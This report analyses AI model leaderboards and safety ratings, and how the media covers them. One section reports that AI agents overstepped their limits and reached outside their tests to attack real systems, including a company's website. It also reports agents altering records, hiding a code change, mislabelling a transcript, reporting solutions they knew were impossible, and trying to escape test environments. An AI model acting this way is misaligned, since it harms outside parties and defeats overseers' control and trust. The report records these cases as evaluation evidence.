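Anthropic is at or near the top in every rating, including the CAIS dashboard. Mistral's results vary more. It came last in the AI Safety Index, but its large model, when run with a filter, matched GPT-4o in the English AILuminate table, and MLCommons graded the same setup Very Good in French. Five companies have both an AI Safety Index grade and a SaferAI score, and their order is the same in both except that Google and Meta swap places. The rank correlation is 0.9, where 1 would be perfect agreement, but five companies are too few to conclude much from.

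This agreement also comes partly from shared sources. FLI uses SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain and CAIS's tests for part of its current harms domain. If CAIS's tests were unfair to a company, FLI's grade could repeat the error, and a reader would see two organisations apparently confirming each other.

Investors have used similar ratings for longer. ESG ratings score companies on their environmental, social and governance record, and investors may use them to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six of the main ESG raters and found that correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, with an average of 0.54. By comparison, credit ratings from Moody's and S&P, which assess whether a borrower will repay, had a correlation of 0.92.

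Berg and colleagues then separated the disagreement into three causes. Raters differ in scope when one counts something that another ignores, such as lobbying. They differ in measurement when they judge the same thing by different evidence. For example, one may judge a firm's treatment of workers by staff turnover, and another by lawsuits. They differ in weight when they disagree about how much each thing matters. To tell these causes apart, Berg and colleagues sorted the raters' 709 indicators into 64 common categories and estimated how much weight each rater gave to each category.

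Measurement accounted for 56% of the disagreement, scope for 38% and weight for 6%. So even if the raters had agreed on what to count and how much weight to give it, more than half of the disagreement would have remained.

Nobody has done the same calculation for AI safety ratings, and there are too few companies and raters to do it well, but all three causes are easy to find in these ratings.

Differences in scope probably explain more of the disagreement here than they do among ESG ratings, because AILuminate assesses replies to single messages, while SaferAI assesses policy documents. Scope also matters within the AI Safety Index. Meta came fourth overall but got a D− in the current harms domain, below the C− given to the Chinese developers Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, which both ranked lower overall.

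Stelling and colleagues ranked Meta above Google DeepMind, while other ratings ranked it below. They also attribute this difference to scope. Meta's framework describes specific ways a catastrophe could happen, while Google DeepMind's uses wording that leaves more to discretion. AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, but it considers much more than frameworks, such as safety research.

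Differences in what the ratings grade can't be the whole explanation, though. FLI's reviewers graded frameworks as a separate domain, using SaferAI's own indicators, and still put Google DeepMind (C) ahead of Meta (C−). Since the two ratings covered roughly the same subject here, the remaining disagreement comes from how reviewers interpreted the documents and weighted the parts. They may also have read different versions, since both companies updated their frameworks.

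SaferAI's figures show what weights can do:

| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis | Risk treatment | Governance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |

If risk treatment counted for 40% of the total and the other areas for 20% each, Google DeepMind would pass Meta, by 21.6% to 21%. If governance were left out, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about three points. A one-point lead in such a ranking therefore means very little. But no choice of weights would put xAI ahead of OpenAI, because OpenAI scored higher in all four areas.

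Berg and colleagues also found a "rater effect", in which raters who thought well of a firm overall tended to score it higher in individual categories. The same could happen in the AI Safety Index, where a reviewer may grade the same well-known company in several domains. FLI keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check for this effect or see how closely the seven reviewers agreed. SaferAI publishes the reasoning and quotations behind all 780 of its scores, so readers can see why each was given.

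### Do safety tests just measure capability?

Safety ratings could agree with each other and still measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a paper led from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), argues that many safety benchmarks mostly track general capability. A developer could then raise a model's "safety" score by making the model bigger, and present ordinary progress as safety work.

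They collected the scores of dozens of models on standard capability benchmarks and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the single weighted sum that best captures the differences between models. For model $m$ this gives a capability score

$$C_m=\sum_b w_b\, z_{mb}$$

where $z_{mb}$ is the model's standardised score on benchmark $b$ and $w_b$ is the weight that the method assigns to it. This one number explained about three quarters of the variation between models. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between $C_m$ and each safety benchmark. A correlation near 1 means that the more capable models are also the ones that look safer.

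The correlation with capability was about 0.8 for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement, and TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. It was negative for Machiavelli, at about −0.5, so more capable models tended to behave worse. For WMDP, which tests knowledge useful for building weapons, it was close to −0.9, since a model that knows more in general also knows more about dangerous subjects.

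The formula used to score a model could matter as much as the subject being graded. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Ren and colleagues found that calibration had a correlation with capability above 0.9 when they measured it with the Brier score, but only about 0.2 when they used a measure of calibration error alone.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between a model's confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Suppose one model is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence, while another is right 60% of the time and always reports 60%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are $0.95 \times 0.05 = 0.0475$ and $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$, so the more accurate model's score is about five times better.

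A correlation with capability doesn't show that a safety benchmark is useless. If more capable models give less dangerous medical advice, patients are safer, whatever caused the improvement. The safetywashing argument is strongest against a developer that claims credit for special safety work, and it matters less to a buyer who only wants to know which model behaves better.

A correlation also depends on which models are in the sample. The leading developers have more money for both safety training and capability, so the two could rise together even if neither caused the other. Across a sample that runs from weak models to strong ones, scores on a safety test may follow capability closely even if the difference between two leading models' scores has some other cause.

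Later tests were designed to measure honesty separately from accuracy. MASK, now part of the CAIS dashboard, first elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether the model will contradict them under pressure, so a sincerely mistaken model doesn't count as lying. In *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), Ren, Agarwal and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first for capability and ninth for risk on the dashboard, which also suggests that safety and capability rankings can differ a lot. But Claude Opus 4.5 came second for capability and first for safety, and two models don't establish a trend. The organisation behind the safetywashing argument also chose the dashboard's tests, so these tests may be less prone to the problem than most.

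AILuminate grades don't simply follow capability either. Gemma 2 9B got a better grade than the much more capable GPT-4o, while OLMo 7B, which is close to Gemma in size, was the only system graded Poor. The 8-billion and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 got the same grade.

Company ratings may also partly reflect resources. The top three companies in FLI's AI Safety Index also build the most capable public models. They might be more careful, or they might have more staff to write policies, run tests and answer surveys. Stelling and colleagues stopped counting research papers and model cards partly because counting them could favour larger companies. xAI is an exception, since it has plenty of money and still failed the index.

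### Safety tests inside general indices

Safety counts for much less in general indices. Artificial Analysis publishes a Decision Index for models that make quick choices, such as sorting documents, and report how confident they are. Its first version gave 25% of the weight to WildGuardTest, which measures how well a model recognises harmful prompts and replies, and 25% to each of three other tests.

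In November 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) removed the test for spotting harmful content from the index because of "high saturation". This makes sense for a ranking, but a buyer may care more about whether a model passes than where it ranks. Without the test, the index can't show that a new model has become worse at this.

The new version does reward models for being honest about their confidence. If a model gives its chosen answer a probability $p$, and $c$ is 1 when the answer is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for that question is

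$$50\,\bigl(1+c-(p-c)^2\bigr)$$

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 9.5, and one given with 50% confidence scores 37.5. This usefully penalises confident mistakes, but the average combines accuracy with the Brier score, so it has the weakness that Ren and colleagues found. The two perfectly calibrated models in the example above would score about 95 and 68.

The Intelligence Index has no benchmark devoted to safety. The closest thing is a rule in AutomationBench-AA that gives a model no credit for a task if it breaks a guardrail, and that benchmark makes up only 5% of the index. Suppose a model could finish all 657 of the benchmark's office tasks but broke a guardrail in 66 of them, about one in ten. Under Artificial Analysis's weights, it would lose half a point from its index total. Its developer could make up the loss by raising its score on FrontierCode, the software benchmark,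 by 3.3 points.

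## Does a high rank predict dependable behaviour in use?

A ranking helps someone choose a model only if the models near the top also do better on tasks outside the ranking. The leading models' hallucination rates showed that rank is a poor guide to one part of reliability, admitting ignorance. The evidence on consistency, performance on real work and staying within instructions comes from newer tests and a few accidents.

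### Right once, or right every time

Google researchers built a test of consistency from questions that most people find easy, and put 544 of them to 18 models (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026, *Humanity's First Exam*). One question shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

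The questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. Kelly and colleagues scored the answers in several ways:

| Measure | What the model has to do | Top five models |
|---|---|---|
| Single try | Answer a question correctly on one attempt | 96% to 98% |
| Ceiling | Succeed at least once in several attempts at a family | 100% |
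| Floor | Succeed consistently, across repeated attempts and variations | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

The ceiling of 100% means that the top five models can handle every family in the exam. They just don't do so every time.

A single-try average doesn't show how a model's errors are spread. Suppose a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random. The chance that it gets $k$ questions in a row right is $0.97^k$, which is 89% for four questions, 54% for 20 and 5% for 100. A company that gave it a hundred easy jobs a day should expect a mistake almost every day. If the errors instead always fell on the same few questions, users could plan around them.

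An average can also hide an area where a model is weak. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text. The overall score therefore probably understates how well a model handles text-only work and overstates how well it handles visual tasks such as counting boxes in photographs.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was the most consistent model, with 92.4%. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) points out that no model from the exam's own maker came first. Astra also ranked second on the Intelligence Index that month, so in this case a high rank did go with consistency. But its hallucination rate of 59% was the highest among the leading models compared earlier. A buyer could call Astra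 the most or the least reliable of the leaders, depending on whether they judged it by consistency or by hallucination rate.

The exam probably understates how well models handle easy, everyday questions. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Two of those models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If new models make the same kinds of mistakes as their predecessors, this choice may have helped OpenAI a little. The exam also consists only of single questions and answers, so it doesn't test the long tasks that businesses increasingly give to AI agents.

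Consistency is much rarer on longer tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) had seven models attempt about 100 expert-written software tasks five times each. Of the 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on every run, and 14 earned no credit on any run. The other 94% fell in between.

The two leading models in that test were Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that they also shared first place on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) in October, with 169 each. Yet the correlation between their scores on individual tasks was only 0.42, so one model's scores account for about 18% of the variation in the other's. Models that tie on an index can still fail at different tasks. These two were at least 40 points apart on 14 tasks, with Opus ahead on eight and Astra on six.

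### Real work

Epoch AI has tested models on work its own staff do. In the October 2026 round, it gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. The models had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

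Graders compared the results with a rubric listing what Epoch AI would expect from an employee. A model's score is the share of those items it met, and 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to the model. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each.

A score of 65% doesn't mean the models did 65% of the work, because a model can collect points on easy items and miss the most important one. When Astra ran a pilot experiment, it set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every one of these tasks if a person had submitted it.

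The November round tested the next versions. Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, even though the two roughly tie at the top of the ECI.

A gap of 17 points between two models can come from very few tasks. On a set of 11, two models would be 17 points apart if they tied on seven tasks and one led the other by 47 points on each of the remaining four. The *ExpertCrowd-SWE* results show that strong models often differ by nearly that much on a single task, in either direction. When each model gets only one attempt per task, luck also affects the gap.

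Still, the October round was similar, with GPT-6 Astra three points ahead of Fable 5.1 on the ECI but only level with it on Epoch AI's work tasks. In both rounds, the Claude model did better against its rival than the index implied. The mix of subjects may be one reason. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* broke the index down by field. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. Epoch AI's tasks involve building data tools and no advanced mathematics, so a lead that rests on mathematics may not help much there.

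A second test of professional work, published within ten days of the first, used different tasks and ranked the same two models in the opposite order. The research firm SemiAnalysis runs this benchmark, GDPx, which has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but describes it as bad at software engineering. Someone choosing between the models has to look at which test contains work like their own.

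The finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard also needs some care. Epoch AI removed a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try, and its staff now partly automate that step. Models will keep failing the test if Epoch AI removes tasks once models can do them.

### What Arena's voters reward

Arena's scores come from people judging answers to their own questions, which seems closer to ordinary use than any exam. In a preliminary draft, *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (2025), the economist El Hadi Caoui used about 85,000 votes on English prompts from mid-2024 and mid-2025 to study what these voters preferred.

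Caoui treats each answer as having an appeal to the voter, which in simplified form is

$$U = \beta_1 X_{\text{answer}} + \beta_2 X_{\text{model}} + \xi + \varepsilon$$

$X_{\text{answer}}$ describes the answer's style, such as its length, formatting and tone. $X_{\text{model}}$ describes what the model can do, including its score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. $\xi$ is whatever else makes a model popular, and $\varepsilon$ is chance. The voter picks the answer with more appeal, or votes "both bad" if neither is good enough. The weights $\beta$ can vary between people and between prompts, and Caoui estimated by how much.

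The table converts some of the estimates into Arena points. The last column gives the share of voters whose reaction to a typical prompt would be the opposite of the average voter's.

| Difference between two otherwise equal answers | Effect for an average voter | Voters with the opposite taste |
|---|---|---|
| Model is 10 points higher on the Intelligence Index | +59 | almost none |
| Answer is about 1,200 tokens longer | +121 | 26% |
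| Answer includes a table | +36 | 40% |
| Answer is tentative instead of neutral | −37 | 20% |

Almost everyone prefers the more capable model, but people disagree a good deal about style. A high Arena score is therefore a better guide to a model's general ability than to whether a particular person will like its answers. Voters' preferences also depended on the type of prompt, with models that had higher coding scores doing better on coding and mathematics prompts but worse on at least half of the writing, casual and information-seeking prompts.

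None of this shows that voters can tell when an answer is true. Caoui doesn't observe whether answers are correct, and assumes that correctness comes with a model's capability. Voters may have noticed that the stronger models made fewer errors, or they may have liked those models' answers for being fuller and more relevant. Length poses the same problem here as in Arena's own study of style. Caoui's study used a version of the Intelligence Index that averaged seven tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, none of which penalised guessing.

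Arena votes discourage models from admitting ignorance, which a dependable model should do. Caoui's "tentative" category includes "I don't know" and phrases such as "this might help", and voters disliked a tentative tone in every kind of conversation. A language model sorted the answers by tone, so the category is rough, and it can't show how voters treat an honest "I don't know" on its own. But a model that hedged in a fifth of its answers would lose about seven Arena points, the gap between the top two text models in November 2026. A developer could gain those points by training the model to sound more certain.

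A high Arena score is reasonable evidence that a model knows a lot, but weak evidence that any particular confident sentence it writes is true. A gap of a few points between two models shouldn't be read as a difference in truthfulness.

### Staying within instructions

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their agents had done things nobody had asked for. Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. Anthropic searched its records for cases in which models had reached systems outside their tests. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, some of the models Anthropic found had attacked real systems, including a company's website.

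Those four cases resulted partly from how the tests were set up. An outside partner had built the tests, and a configuration error left the models connected to the internet while their instructions described a simulation without it. The models also ran without the safeguards that come with released products. It would be unfair to treat these cases as ordinary disobedience, but a customer would still want to know how a model behaves when its instructions don't match its surroundings.

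Probably no major index would have registered such behaviour. Arena's text leaderboard records which answer people liked. The ECI and the Vals AI index mostly record whether models got their tasks right. The Intelligence Index comes closest, with the guardrail rule in AutomationBench-AA, but that rule barely affects the total score. None of the tests on the Center for AI Safety's dashboard covers an agent overstepping during a routine job. The Future of Life Institute could have counted the incidents against the companies, but the current edition of its index only covers the period up to 3 June, before the autumn disclosures.

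Even a benchmark aimed at this problem would struggle, because serious breaches are rare. Suppose a model breaks its limits in a fraction $r$ of tasks. The chance that it completes $n$ tasks without a breach is

$$(1-r)^n$$

which stays above 5% as long as $r$ is less than about $3/n$. AutomationBench-AA has 657 tasks. A model could go through all of them once with a perfect record and still plausibly break its limits once in every 220 tasks. For an agent that does a thousand tasks a week, that is four or five breaches a week. Anthropic needed hundreds of millions of transcripts to find its cases, and no aggregator has anything like that many.

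For now, developers do most of the measurement themselves. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a new test of whether the model stays within limits, based on an earlier incident involving Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. OpenAI calls Astra its most aligned model, but here it is evaluating its own model. Anthropic has published case studies on its alignment blog of agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript, partly so that outside evaluators can measure similar failures.

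Developers have also added protection around their models. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a filter for the company's test environments that detects a model trying to escape, blocks the action and alerts a person. If customers' agents run behind similar filters, their safety will depend on the filter as well as the model, and a ranking of models won't cover the filter.

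### Where scores do carry over

Rankings have some value because a model's strength on one test helps predict its performance on the next. Caoui's study provides some of the best evidence. It found that the Intelligence Index predicted the preferences of Arena's voters, who write their own prompts and so ask questions outside the index's tests. With style held constant, a ten-point lead on the index corresponded to about 58% of the votes that picked a winner. This is a correlation across models, though, and newer models tend to be better at almost everything.

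Similarly, the image models that people preferred on arena sites often scored higher on *GenOlympiad* (2026), a new benchmark for 25 image models. In Epoch AI's October round, the open-weight models trailed the leading closed ones and struggled even with well-defined tasks, roughly as their general reputation would suggest.

Within a single field, models that do well on some problems also tend to do well on others. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of problems in materials research, compared models' scores on each problem with their scores on all the others. The correlation was positive for 73% of the 177 problems on which the models' scores differed, with a median of 0.36. That is enough to keep the top of the ranking stable. When the researchers redrew the set of problems at random 10,000 times, GPT-6 Astra came first in 97% of the draws. On about a quarter of the problems, though, models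 that were better overall did not tend to score higher.

Scores on one test most clearly fail to predict scores on another when the first test is saturated. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on an older materials benchmark but were 18.7 points apart on *FrontierMat*.

Models with equal scores can also differ in honesty. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) gave 13 models 52 standard engineering problems. Eleven models solved at least 45, and four solved all 52. The researchers also tested whether the models would reject a problem with a false premise, and found that they still differed. Some models noticed that a problem was impossible but reported a solution anyway.

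No one seems to have tracked a major index's models in ordinary use and counted how often the higher-ranked one did better. Until someone does, a gap of ten points between two models is a fair reason to expect better work from the higher one, but if the gap is only one or two points, it is worth trying both on the intended job.

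## What do headlines leave out, and what do readers take from them?

Many people who hear about a ranking never open the table behind it. They see a headline based on one or two numbers that someone picked from dozens. AA-Omniscience, the test of factual recall described earlier, led to two very different headlines within days of its launch.

### One benchmark, two winners

Artificial Analysis launched the test on 16 November 2025. The announcement by Jackson and colleagues included the heading "Claude sweeps the hallucination leaderboard". Anthropic's models had the three lowest hallucination rates, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rates above 80%.

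Google released Gemini 3 Pro two days later. The technology news site The Decoder then ran the headline "Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark, but hallucination rates remain high". The site reported that the new model had a net score of 13, well ahead of Claude 4.1 Opus on 4.8, and a hallucination rate of 88%.

The counts in this table follow from the published accuracy and hallucination rates:

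| Out of every 100 questions | Correct | Wrong | Abstained or partially correct | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 62 | 26% | about −6 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48% | 4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53 | 41 | 6 | 88% | 13 |

Both headlines were accurate. Anthropic's models were the least likely to guess when they lacked the answer, and Gemini 3 Pro had the largest surplus of right answers over wrong ones because it answered more questions correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) reports that the model's lead was much bigger in accuracy than in net score because of its high hallucination rate.

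Gemini 3 Pro topped a reliability benchmark despite giving almost twice as many wrong answers as Claude 4.5 Haiku, which someone who remembered only the ranking would probably not expect. If the benchmark deducted two points for a wrong answer instead of one, Claude 4.1 Opus would score higher than Gemini.

The Claude headline could also mislead. A "sweep" describes the models' ranking, and two of the three winning models still gave a wrong answer to 48% of the questions they did not answer correctly. Haiku, which ranked first, gave more wrong answers than right ones.

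Newspaper headlines also report a model's rank without its score. The Independent covered the same Gemini release under the headline *New Google AI posts top marks in 'Humanity's Last Exam'*. The model scored 37.5%, a record for that very hard test but far below what "top marks" usually means.

### What drops out

Headlines leave out, first of all, how often a model answered wrongly and how often it declined to answer. At one point in 2026, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B as the model with the lowest hallucination rate, at 1%. It is a tiny model, with about a billion parameters, and other models of that size answered only about 6% or 7% of the questions correctly. It almost certainly came first by declining nearly every question. A headline could accurately call it the model that hallucinates least, but that would be terrible advice for someone choosing a model to buy.

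Headlines rarely have room for the effort setting, and sometimes the reporter doesn't know it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview reached the top of the Intelligence Index, the education company DeepLearning.AI marked its reasoning level as "unspecified" in *Gemini Takes the Lead*. The setting can matter more than the choice of model. In results from early 2026, Jackson and colleagues listed GPT-5.1's hallucination rate as 51% at high effort and 90% with reasoning turned off.

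More effort doesn't always lower the hallucination rate, either. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 85% at low effort and 91% at high effort. But its accuracy also rose, from 47% to 56%, so its wrong answers fell from about 45% of all questions to 40%. A reader who saw only the hallucination rates would conclude that the extra effort made the model worse.

Margins of error are often missing from the figures journalists receive. The November 2025 announcement gave Claude 4.5 Haiku's hallucination rate as 28% in one paragraph and 26% in another, with no margin for either. The discrepancy may have been a slip or the result of a second test run. It didn't affect Haiku's first place, but a two-point gap often separates adjacent models in a ranking.

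The Decoder noted in its Gemini 3 Pro story that it had no breakdown of the model's results by field. Nobody had published one, so a law firm couldn't tell whether the new leader was any good at law. The article did include a chart of older models by field. According to its caption, Google appeared to do worst of the major commercial developers in every category. The headline put Google first, but it and the caption could both be right because they described different models.

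A change of test version can make progress look like decline. VentureBeat's *Google unveils Gemini 3* reported that Gemini 3 Pro led the Intelligence Index with 73. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* later reported that its successor led with 57. Between the two stories, Artificial Analysis had replaced three of the index's ten tests, which covered general knowledge, school-competition mathematics and coding, with AA-Omniscience and two others. A reader comparing the stories could think that Google's best model had lost 16 points.

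Artificial Analysis warns on its site, in a note beside its AA-Omniscience chart, that most scores fell in October 2026 because the questions changed, not because the models got worse. A news story from September has no such note.

Headlines also stay online after the ranking changes. Claude 4.1 Opus held first place on net score for two days before Gemini 3 Pro overtook it. The model with the lowest hallucination rate has also changed. A 2026 list from Artificial Analysis ranks Grok 4.20 first, at 17%, with no Claude model in the top three.

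### Figures that change on the way

Some coverage misreports numbers as well as leaving out context. For example, several publications gave different meanings to Gemini 3 Pro's 88% figure.

The Decoder's *Analysts say Google now leads the AI performance race* reported that the model had reached "88 percent accuracy in knowledge tests". That figure was its hallucination rate, so the article presented the model's worst result as its best. Its actual accuracy was 53%. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* correctly labeled the 88% as the hallucination rate but defined that rate as wrong answers divided by all answers. This definition doesn't fit the article's own figures, because it also gave the model's accuracy as 54%, and right and wrong answers would then add up to 142%.

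Another DeepLearning.AI article, *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning*, defined the measure correctly and compared Gemini's 88% with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Articles can also mistakenly attribute a bad number to the wrong company's product, or to the wrong version. The Decoder reported a hallucination rate of 81% for GPT-5.1, but in the paper by Jackson and colleagues, that figure is for the older GPT-5. GPT-5.1's rate at high effort was about 30 percentage points lower, so readers of the article couldn't see that OpenAI had made a large improvement.

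Aggregators make such errors themselves. The summary on the early-2026 results page by Jackson and colleagues gave Claude 4.1 Opus a hallucination rate of 0%, compared with 48% at launch. The full list of rates on the same page had no entry for that model, so the software that wrote the summary probably read a missing value as zero. A journalist in a hurry would copy the summary without checking the list.

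### One release, several stories

Sometimes all the numbers are accurate, but the story depends on which index the writer picks. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described "distinct stories" from its two main indexes when OpenAI released the model in September. On the Coding Agent Index, Astra scored 67, matching Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task. On the Intelligence Index, it scored 61, the same as OpenAI's previous model and five points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

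The French trade site LeMagIT headlined its article *GPT-6 Astra : les évaluateurs indépendants tempèrent les affirmations d'OpenAI* (2026), or "GPT-6 Astra: independent evaluators temper OpenAI's claims". It put the flat overall score first and left the significant reduction in hallucinations to the summary underneath. That reduction, from 92% to 51%, was arguably the most important change for anyone who relies on the model for facts.

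In South Korea, the reporter Seo Hyo-bin (2026) drew a different lesson from the same 61 points in *오픈AI 최신 AI 아스트라가 5위?* ("OpenAI's latest AI, Astra, is fifth?"). Astra had come joint fifth out of 202 models, while the head of Nvidia was declaring that artificial general intelligence had arrived. Seo reported that the gap between the ranking and this claim had led people to doubt the index. One Reddit user asked how far anyone could trust a benchmark that gave Astra the same score as its predecessor.

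The Reddit user had already decided that Astra was better and used that belief to judge the ranking, instead of using the ranking to judge Astra. The doubt may have been reasonable, since a general index can miss a real improvement in one area. But if readers accept a score when it matches their impression and blame the test when it doesn't, few of them will change their minds because of a score.

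Aggregators also write headlines about rank. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis introduced GPT-6.2 Astra as "the #2 model in the Intelligence Index". The headline left out the model's 59% hallucination rate. It also left out that the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol matched the old GPT-6 Astra's index score for about 15% of the cost per task, which many buyers would want to know.

### Has anyone measured the coverage or its effect?

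These examples show that omissions and errors happen, but not how often. To find that out, somebody would have to count how many stories in a large sample of benchmark news gave the level, the effort setting, the version and so on, and nobody seems to have published such a count.

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) looks at which risks AI news emphasises, and notes that studies of the coverage mostly map its themes and sentiment. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compares moral narratives around the world and finds a "cautionary bias" in North American news. Neither paper deals with how journalists handle scores.

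*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) includes the media in a computer simulation of developers and evaluators. In each round, a simulated news outlet picks headlines from leaderboard changes, safety incidents, regulatory action and company announcements. The researchers set in advance how much weight the outlet gives to each, so the simulation provides no evidence about real news coverage. They suggest changing these weights to see whether developers would then invest in whatever the media covered, but they haven't run that experiment.

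No survey seems to have asked a general sample of people whether they have heard of Arena or Artificial Analysis, or whether they trust them. The closest is probably the one in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), but its questions cover people's own experience with chatbots and don't mention rankings. It asked how believable and accurate people found chatbots' answers, how often they had received false ones in the past 30 days, why they double-checked answers, and when they would want to know that a chatbot wasn't confident.

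No one appears to have run an experiment that shows some people a headline and others the full results, then asks both groups how many false answers they expect from the model. Without such an experiment, claims that rankings make the public trust AI too much or too little are guesses.

### What computer scientists say

Most of the direct evidence about readers comes from interviews, nearly all with professionals. For *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer science researchers (five PhD students, one master's student and two postdocs) for 30 to 45 minutes each. Three worked on language processing, two on human-computer interaction, two on systems or privacy and one in another field.

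Five of the eight participants had known little or nothing about leaderboards beforehand. Seven chose models mainly on the advice of colleagues and other people they trusted, and one said this advice made up 90% of the decision. They trusted their peers more than independent testers, and independent testers more than developers. Several waited for others to try a new model first. One described a cycle in which everyone is amazed by each release and then disappointed.

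Sadeghi and colleagues' main finding, which they call a paradox, is that people who distrusted the rankings still used them. One participant treated a ranking as "a prior to somehow limit my search space", meaning a rough first guess about which models were worth trying. This is a sensible way to use weak evidence, so the finding may not be much of a paradox.

Sadeghi and colleagues attribute the pattern to all eight participants, but their tally of themes records sceptical use of leaderboards for six, and only three who used them to narrow down their options. The five who barely knew the leaderboards are unlikely to have relied on them. The interviewer showed everyone examples before asking for opinions, so some of the distrust may have been a first impression.

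All eight participants preferred rankings based on people's votes to rankings based on fixed tests, because they found votes easier to understand and closer to real use. One had no idea what a score of 68% or 72% on MMLU, a well-known exam-style benchmark, meant. This preference is a little worrying because votes are a poor check on factual errors, and even these highly educated readers preferred them.

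Seven of the eight participants wanted leaderboards to show cost, and five wanted separate scores for different tasks. Participants also asked for margins of error and hallucination figures. Artificial Analysis now publishes costs and hallucination rates, and Arena publishes margins of error, so part of the problem is that this information doesn't reach the people who want it.

Eight interviews can reveal a way of thinking and the reasons behind it, but not how common it is. The participants were recruited through one Canadian university's computer science department and personal referrals, not at random. Even in a random sample, five out of eight would be compatible with a true share of anywhere from about a quarter to nine tenths of all such researchers. Sadeghi and colleagues don't claim that their results generalise.

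The result on awareness is still suggestive. Five out of eight computer scientists barely knew the leaderboards, even though everyone in the study had to have some familiarity with language models, so the general public probably doesn't know them well either.

The finding about peers is harder to interpret because a colleague who recommends a model may have picked it from a leaderboard, or from a post by someone who used one. Rankings could then influence people who have never looked at one, and interviews about where people get advice wouldn't reveal this influence.

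### What practitioners do with a score

An earlier study, *More than Marketing?*, covered a wider range of jobs. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people in the United States in September 2024. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy. The group included a nurse, a chief technology officer and a venture capitalist.

All of them used benchmarks to compare models, but a bad score mattered more than a good one. A sharp drop could lead a team to look for a mistake or end a project, which one engineer called a "hammer blow". A high score didn't guarantee that anyone would use the model.

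Researchers were usually satisfied if a model beat the previous best, partly because journals and conferences expect it. People in product and policy jobs needed to know whether the model was good enough, which a ranking can't show. One participant gave the example of several models scoring between 70% and 80% on a legal benchmark. A firm might want to wait for 95%, or it might find that human lawyers score 60% and the models are already doing well. Many participants had built their own tests for this reason.

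A software developer said he had "never seen someone launch or not launch" because of a benchmark, but the study's coding suggests that this isn't universal. Hardy and colleagues marked ten passages in the transcripts in which a benchmark result directly decided something, 14 in which it influenced a decision and two in which it had no influence. They counted passages rather than people, so one person could account for several.

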